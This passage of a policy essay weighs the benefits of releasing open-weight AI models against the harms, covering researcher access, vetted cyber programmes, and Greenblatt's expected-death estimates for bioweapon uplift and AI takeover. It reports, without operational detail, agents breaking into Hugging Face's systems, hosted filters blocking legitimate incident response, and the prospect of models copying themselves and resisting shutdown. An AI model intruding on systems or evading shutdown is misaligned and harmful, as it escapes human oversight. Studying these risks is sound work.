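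The developer can also limit what investigators ask. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Unlike open weights for some other model, a legal right to query the main model would have helped them.

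Governments could create such a right, and their own testers can use information that nobody should publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests pairing government AI institutes with intelligence and biosecurity agencies. Testers could then draw on classified data and pass on guidance without revealing the details.

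Government testing, however, is a poor replacement for open-ended research. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models measured how capable the models were and how readily they complied with dangerous requests. Officials need to know this, but such results don't explain how a flaw arose or how to remove it. National testing also has limited reach. Amodei, who wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, wrote in Anthropic's July statement that the tests would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

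### Access for security professionals

People who defend computer systems need a strong model as a tool, and many don't want to study the model itself. The *Cyber Verification Program*, which Anthropic reorganised into three tiers in October 2026, gives approved applicants access to the company's most capable models with fewer blocks on security work.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
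|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks to test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

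No tier lets a customer inspect Claude's internals or change its weights. The programme can replace an open model for a company that wants to check its own software, but it does little for interpretability or safeguards research.

It is much wider than the access Anthropic offered in the spring, when Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that others spent two months lobbying for access, and that by June Anthropic had extended it to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI was also vetting security researchers for access to its models.

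Vetting necessarily excludes people, including some with good reasons to apply. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm an organisation's identity, whether anyone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and whether its main customers are military, intelligence or police agencies. It reviews every top-tier application with the US government. A security team in a country that the US government distrusts might be refused even if its work is entirely defensive.

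Approved users must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and Anthropic can limit or withdraw their access if it sees them breaking its rules. Anthropic also warns that its filters will sometimes block work that a user's tier permits.

Customers can lose access without doing anything wrong. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). No government or company can switch off a model that a defender has already downloaded.

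### When filters blocked the defenders at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's staff ran into these limits during the July intrusion. They had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to work out what the intruder had done, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading models through commercial interfaces. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out.

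The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The log contained some of the company's credentials, but because the model ran locally, none of this material had to leave the company's systems.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model and prepare to run it themselves before an incident. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company's business is hosting open models, so it stands to benefit if defenders follow this advice, but its account of the problem is specific and plausible.

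Vetted access might have solved part of this problem. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers incident response, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its own trusted-access programme, according to the security company Vectra AI. But a defender has to apply before the emergency, since even a two-day review is slow when an intruder is already inside. Many small organisations won't think to apply until they need access. They would also still have to send their logs to another company.

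This is a strong case for letting defenders have open models, but it does little to support the argument for early release. GLM-5.2 helped because it was one of the strongest open models of its time. A model weak enough to be harmless might not have managed the analysis. Hugging Face also did not need to discover anything about GLM-5.2 that would make later models safer. The lesson for developers was about the filters on closed models, and Hugging Face learned it by using those models.

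### Releasing small models, or releasing in stages

Developers could also publish only small models, which are enough for much of the safety research that uses open weights. They can design these models for research. O'Brien and colleagues published the models from their filtering experiment, so others can compare models that differ mainly in whether their training data included material on biological threats, which commercial releases rarely allow.

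Researchers would need a variety of small models, because models of similar size can give different results. In the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues found that auditors that saw only the text of replies scored 0.78 on a Mistral model with 24 billion weights and 0.91 on a Gemma model with 27 billion. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Researchers also can't use small models to find a problem that appears only with greater size or longer training.

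In a staged release, a developer opens a model gradually as it gathers evidence that the model is safe. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that many experts favour this approach. Thinking Machines proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, judging both the model and how well prepared the rest of society is.

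A more specific proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, by Özcan and colleagues, would let developers publish most models freely. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Other people could experiment with the model in sandboxes, which are controlled environments that don't give users the weights. Better ways of tracing copies might later allow wider release, though some models might never become safe enough to open.

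The restricted download is the weak point, because recipients can leak the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave the first Llama models to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online. Özcan and colleagues would require recipients to meet security standards, but if 500 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99%. Sandboxes avoid this danger, but they cost money to build, run and monitor. Özcan and colleagues expect developers who believe in openness to pay for them.

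If a staged release ends with publishing the weights, months of safe use behind filters show little about what people will do once they can remove those filters. Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights gave defenders some warning but didn't make the published model safer.

Modular training, which confines sensitive knowledge to removable parts of a model, could make the choice between publishing and withholding weights less stark. AE Studio developed the method with Anthropic, and Amodei cited it in July as a promising way to make open weights safer.

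Roland and colleagues measure the effect of removal by comparing the reduced model with earlier versions of an ordinary model, saved during training. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the reduced model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a test on children's stories, a small model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module they kept and 0.61 on one whose module they removed. A model trained on data filtered to exclude the removed topic scored 0.65. Neither removal nor filtering reduced the score to zero, because general knowledge about stories helps with any topic.

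Roland and colleagues report that the modules isolated sensitive knowledge better than filtering did when only half the training data was labelled. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as harmless, but the relevant module could still learn from dangerous text that nobody had labelled. This matters because nobody can label all of a large model's training data perfectly.

There is less evidence on how well the method withstands attacks. The simulated attacker retrained the reduced model on about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with far more data or computing power to recover some of the missing ability, and attackers have unlimited time to try once a model is published. Larger models were also better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, although they fell further behind ordinary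 models of their size. Anthropic has not used the method in its products and isn't sure it ever will.

### Research that would still need public weights

Research on how well safeguards survive hostile retraining has the most obvious need for weights that anyone can modify. But this need is partly circular, since the question is most urgent for models that developers publish. If developers published powerful models less often, there would be less need for this research. Researchers can also develop most of the methods on small models, then test them privately on larger ones.

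Public weights are harder to replace for independent checking. Researchers who have downloaded a model can repeat old experiments after a company would have withdrawn the model, and can publish results that embarrass the company without risking their access. Students, researchers without a well-known institution, and people in countries that companies distrust can also take part. Any vetting system will exclude some of these people, because its purpose is to turn some applicants away.

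Researchers also need open models to find out what kinds of restricted access would be good enough. Goyal and colleagues could measure the value of each extra layer only because they had complete access to the language models they tested. If every model were closed, only companies could run that comparison, and they have a financial interest in the answer.

None of this requires every developer to publish its strongest model. Researchers will keep the open models they already have, so a new release should get credit only for what it adds to them. A small model trained with the latest methods might add more than a large one trained with familiar methods. The research case for releasing a large model is strongest when the model shows a behaviour that small models don't and the developer won't let outsiders study that behaviour privately.

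How often that case arises depends on the access companies grant. If outside researchers could examine the leading closed models for months, ask their own questions and publish the answers, public weights would add much less. Few can today. If a company refuses a graduate student's request to look inside its closed model, the student's best substitute is an open-weight model.

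## Weighing the lessons against the harm

Some lessons need published weights, but publishing them also lets people do harm. A developer who wants to know whether a release will make people safer overall has to compare the two:

benefit = extra flaws found × share fixed × share that carries over × later harm avoided per lesson

cost = harm now + later harm from copies that persist + harm from faster AI progress

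Weighing the lessons against the harm requires measuring both in the same unit, such as expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). A 1% chance of a million deaths counts as 10,000 expected deaths.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extra flaws found | Flaws that outsiders find with public weights and would have missed with the next-best form of access |
| Share fixed | The fraction of those flaws for which somebody develops a working remedy |
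| Share that carries over | The fraction of those remedies that developers adopt and that still work in later, stronger systems |
| Later harm avoided per lesson | The expected deaths that one such remedy prevents |
| Harm now | Expected deaths from misuse soon after release, beyond what closed models and existing tools would have made possible |
| Later harm from copies that persist | Expected deaths from misuse in later years, including misuse of copies that people have trained further |
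| Harm from faster AI progress | Expected deaths because release brings dangerous systems sooner, before safety work is ready; this is negative if release slows progress |

Suppose outsiders find ten extra flaws, researchers fix half of them, and half of those fixes carry over to later systems. Later developers then have 2.5 useful lessons. If each lesson prevents 1,000 expected deaths, together they prevent 2,500.

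The benefit terms are multiplied together, so the benefit is zero if any one of them is zero. A single large harm can outweigh the benefit, because the harms are added together. There is some evidence about the first three benefit terms, but nobody has measured how many deaths a lesson prevents, because the disasters it would help prevent haven't happened.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a rough comparison of this kind in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), which considers the release of open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

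He estimated that this would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where such models stay closed and have good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic, which would not happen in most years. COVID killed around 30 million people by his figures, and he thought open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, so the rest must come from the increase being larger than 0.1% and from pandemics worse than COVID.

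Greenblatt estimated the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were this large, since they would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to GDP beyond what the same models would add if they stayed closed. He would therefore consider release harmful if it had no effect on later dangers.

He still thought release would probably prevent more deaths than it caused, because he put the chance of an AI takeover, the most extreme form of loss of control, at roughly 30%. He expected takeover and other later dangers to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights could reduce those dangers by helping safety researchers outside AI companies. They could also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help people guard against loss of control and coups by humans using AI.

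Greenblatt didn't calculate how much either effect would lower the risk. He also said that accepting this harm probably wouldn't make sense if he expected governments and companies to handle later risks well. The formula above counts only lessons, so the more the benefit comes from public awareness, the less his conclusion supports the argument for early release.

He also refused to advocate release, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. But he advised people who worry mainly about loss of control not to campaign against such releases. He said developers should at least filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. They should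 also push for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which he thought could remove most of the risk at this level of ability.

One reader thought the 0.1% estimate was too low. Another thought it was too high, pointing out that terrorists rarely choose the attacks that would kill the most people. Greenblatt agreed that this reduced the risk substantially, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such a low probability. A third reader said later dangers could also grow, because pandemics might make societies worse at making decisions just when AI makes good ones most important, and because a country such as North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model, could adapt one it had downloaded.

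The estimate also assumes that closed models have good safeguards. If attackers can easily get the same help from a closed model, publishing an open one causes fewer additional deaths. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives this assumption some support. An early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening when its outer filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

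### Greenblatt's conditions in late 2026

When Greenblatt wrote, it was unclear whether any model had reached the level he was discussing. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's closed o3 model, used skilfully, exceeded the companies' own danger thresholds. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported that gpt-oss fell short of o3 even after OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm.

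According to a guess in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), the best closed models as of April 2026 would, without their safeguards, probably give serious help to would-be bioterrorists who had little training in biology but were very good at using AI. The same piece says nobody knows how large this effect is. Since open models trail closed ones in biology by only a few months, the best open models of late 2026 have probably reached that level too. The figure of 100,000 deaths may therefore now apply to models that people can download, though no attack has happened that could test it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, still treats such an attack as a future event.

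Greenblatt named several developments that would probably make release harmful even by his own reckoning:

- Models speed up algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in the methods for building AI, by perhaps 1.5 times.
- Models can copy themselves and survive without human help.
- Models significantly speed up research into new bioweapons.

He also opposed releases that would reveal important technical advances to rivals, but gave this concern less weight because most AI companies leak so much anyway.

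The condition about algorithmic progress is the easiest to check. In April, Greenblatt estimated that AI was making overall AI progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Algorithmic progress is only part of the total, perhaps 60% to 80% by his account, because companies also train models with more chips and data. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic part, the two speeds are related by:

overall speed = 1 + algorithmic share × (algorithmic speed − 1)

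His April figures imply that AI made algorithmic progress about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, which is below his limit.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a much higher figure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

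Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, so some of the acceleration comes from the extra chips. Applying the formula to each combination of estimates gives:

| Overall speed | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Implied speed of algorithmic progress from AI alone |
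|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 80% | 2.0 to 2.3 times |
| 2 times | 50% | 1.6 to 1.8 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| 1.4 times | 50% | About 1.3 times |

With METR's main estimate, Anthropic's closed models exceed Greenblatt's limit even if AI caused only half of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) gets a similar result of two to three times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. With the lower estimate of overall speed, the models at most reach the limit. Outsiders can't easily determine whether the models exceed it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

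These figures describe a closed company using its own internal models. Open models trail closed ones by about three to seven months on the available tests. If Anthropic's models passed the limit between April and October 2026, open models of similar ability would arrive between July 2026 and May 2027. The later part of that range is more likely because the lag is measured from released models, and Anthropic's staff also use unreleased ones.

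There is less evidence about self-copying. The UK AISI / CAISI tests of Kimi K3 examined hacking, which a model might need to spread. They don't show whether the model could pay for servers or keep running after people tried to shut it down. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology but saw no distinct improvement over earlier models. Good benchmark scores don't show how much a model would speed up research on new bioweapons.

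A developer who accepted Greenblatt's reasoning in 2025 would therefore now have to test for these abilities before every release. Within months, the condition on AI research could rule out releasing a leading open model, if it hasn't already.

### The break-even point

If later AI dangers kill 20% of people on average, and 8 billion people are alive, the expected loss is 1.6 billion deaths. A year of bioterrorism risk at Greenblatt's estimate equals a very small part of that:

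100,000 ÷ (0.20 × 8,000,000,000) = 1/16,000

A release would therefore break even if it lowered the expected share of people killed from 20% to 19.99875%. Someone who thinks the later risk is 100 times smaller expects 16 million deaths, so the release would have to reduce that number by about 0.6% to offset 100,000 deaths.

Both calculations cover one year, but developers can't withdraw released weights, so the harm could continue. Ten years at the same rate would cause a million expected deaths and raise the break-even points to one part in 1,600 and one part in 16. Greenblatt expected the annual death toll to rise as models improved, though better defences against disease could lower it.

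The table shows what happens over one year if release raises or lowers the later risk by 1%, after counting the 100,000 deaths from bioterrorism.

| Expected later deaths | Release lowers later risk by 1% | Release raises later risk by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 15.9 million fewer deaths | 16.1 million more deaths |
| 16 million | 60,000 fewer deaths | 260,000 more deaths |

In both rows, the result depends on whether release lowers or raises the later risk. On Greenblatt's figures, almost any effect on later risk outweighs the bioterrorism deaths. With the smaller later risk, the size of the effect matters too, since a 0.1% reduction would save 16,000 people, far fewer than the 100,000 lost.

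A very large later danger increases the harm from mistakes as well as the value of benefits, so it is not by itself a reason to publish weights. Suppose outside research lowers the later risk by 1%, but faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and raises it by 1.5%. On Greenblatt's figures, the net rise of 0.5% means 8 million more expected deaths, 80 times his annual estimate for bioterrorism.

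In the example with 2.5 lessons, each lesson would have to prevent 40,000 expected deaths to make up for one year. That is 1/40,000 of the larger loss or 1/400 of the smaller one. A general method that every leading company adopts might achieve this, but a fix for one model's odd behavior almost certainly wouldn't.

### Effects on the pace of AI

Open weights can speed up AI development because outsiders improve on what they download. For example, after the image generator Stable Diffusion became public, researchers built ControlNet, which lets users specify a figure's pose or the outlines of a scene. Publishing weights also reveals a model's architecture (how its calculations are arranged), which may save rivals some work.

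Supporters of release can reply that finished weights help safety research more than they help people build better models. Safety researchers often want to test a finished model, whereas people who want to build a better one need training methods and data, which developers can keep private. This argument was good when models were only something to study, but it is weaker once a model can do AI research itself, because anyone with enough chips to run the model can then use it as a researcher.

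Computing power for experiments still limits what that labour can achieve. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress on AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By this formula, a group with ten times the research labour but no more chips for experiments would progress about 3.5 times as fast. The leading companies also have better models than the open-weight ones, so open weights probably speed up less advanced developers more. That could still raise the later risk by bringing more developers close to the most dangerous abilities.

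Greenblatt mentioned, as a more speculative possibility, that open weights could also slow AI by reducing the profits of closed companies. According to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in July 2026 that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". He argued in part that free models would remove the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes pose little threat if customers still value the best models, because those customers will keep paying for them.

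Lost investment would be a benefit to somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast, but the possible slowdown is weak support for release. The effect has been hard to see. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. He also thinks that fierce competition from open models holds prices down. Revenue might have grown even faster without it. A company under financial pressure could also cut safety research before it cut the development of new models.

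### Deaths imposed for an uncertain gain

Even if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm, the people who would die in a pandemic haven't agreed to take that risk. CFG, the think tank that proposed staged access for researchers, points out that the developer alone judges whether to publish, without shared standards. The developer also gains customers and attention from a release, while people all over the world bear the risk.

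One reply is that withholding weights also puts people at risk without their consent, if Greenblatt is right about later dangers. The deaths from release are uncertain too, since they come mostly from a small chance of a pandemic. But the path from a released model to a bioterrorist is clearer than the path to a research result that prevents a disaster years later. Many people also think it is worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them, but the formula treats the two as equal.

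This objection has little force against a model that is too weak to help an attacker. It is much stronger at the level of capability Greenblatt considered. He answered that an impartial body should decide, but no such body exists for releases that affect the whole world.

### The precedent for later releases

Releasing weak models could make it harder to stop releasing them once they become dangerous. Some people therefore want to oppose releases early, before they do much harm, so that withholding models is already normal by then.

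Greenblatt wasn't persuaded, because campaigners would have to oppose a popular cause over releases they might not think very harmful, for what he considered a questionable and fairly small gain. A reader replied that some people should call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that others would trust them after something went wrong. But they would lose that trust if nothing went wrong.

Developers can also change course. The blogger Sophie notes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that Meta, once the strongest advocate of open weights, recently kept its most capable model closed, so its earlier releases evidently didn't commit it to publishing every model. Chinese companies have continued to publish theirs, though.

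Dependence on open models may be a more serious problem than precedent. Businesses build products on these models, and many companies signed the July letter supporting them. The more companies rely on new releases, the more will oppose a limit. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing, when it releases weights, which test results would make it stop releasing them. Customers would know that releases might end, and outsiders could check whether the developer kept its word.

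### Concentration of power if weights stay closed

Keeping weights closed leaves a few companies in control of powerful systems. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who download an open model can decide for themselves. Open weights also reduce the risk that thousands of products will fail in the same way because they all depend on one model. If closed AI would let a company or government seize power, open release might prevent some of the later harm that the formula counts.

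But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. Two groups with the same weights are far from equal if one can run a million copies and the other can run ten. Open releases also don't stop a government from building a better model in secret. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei called powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments his main concern, and said it was irrelevant whether they published the weights.

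The argument that open weights check the power of companies and governments also conflicts with the argument for early release. A model too weak to do great harm is probably also too weak to shift the balance of power, so this reason for openness grows stronger just as the low-stakes period ends. People who make this argument therefore need to defend releasing dangerous models, and they can't do that by citing lessons from harmless ones.
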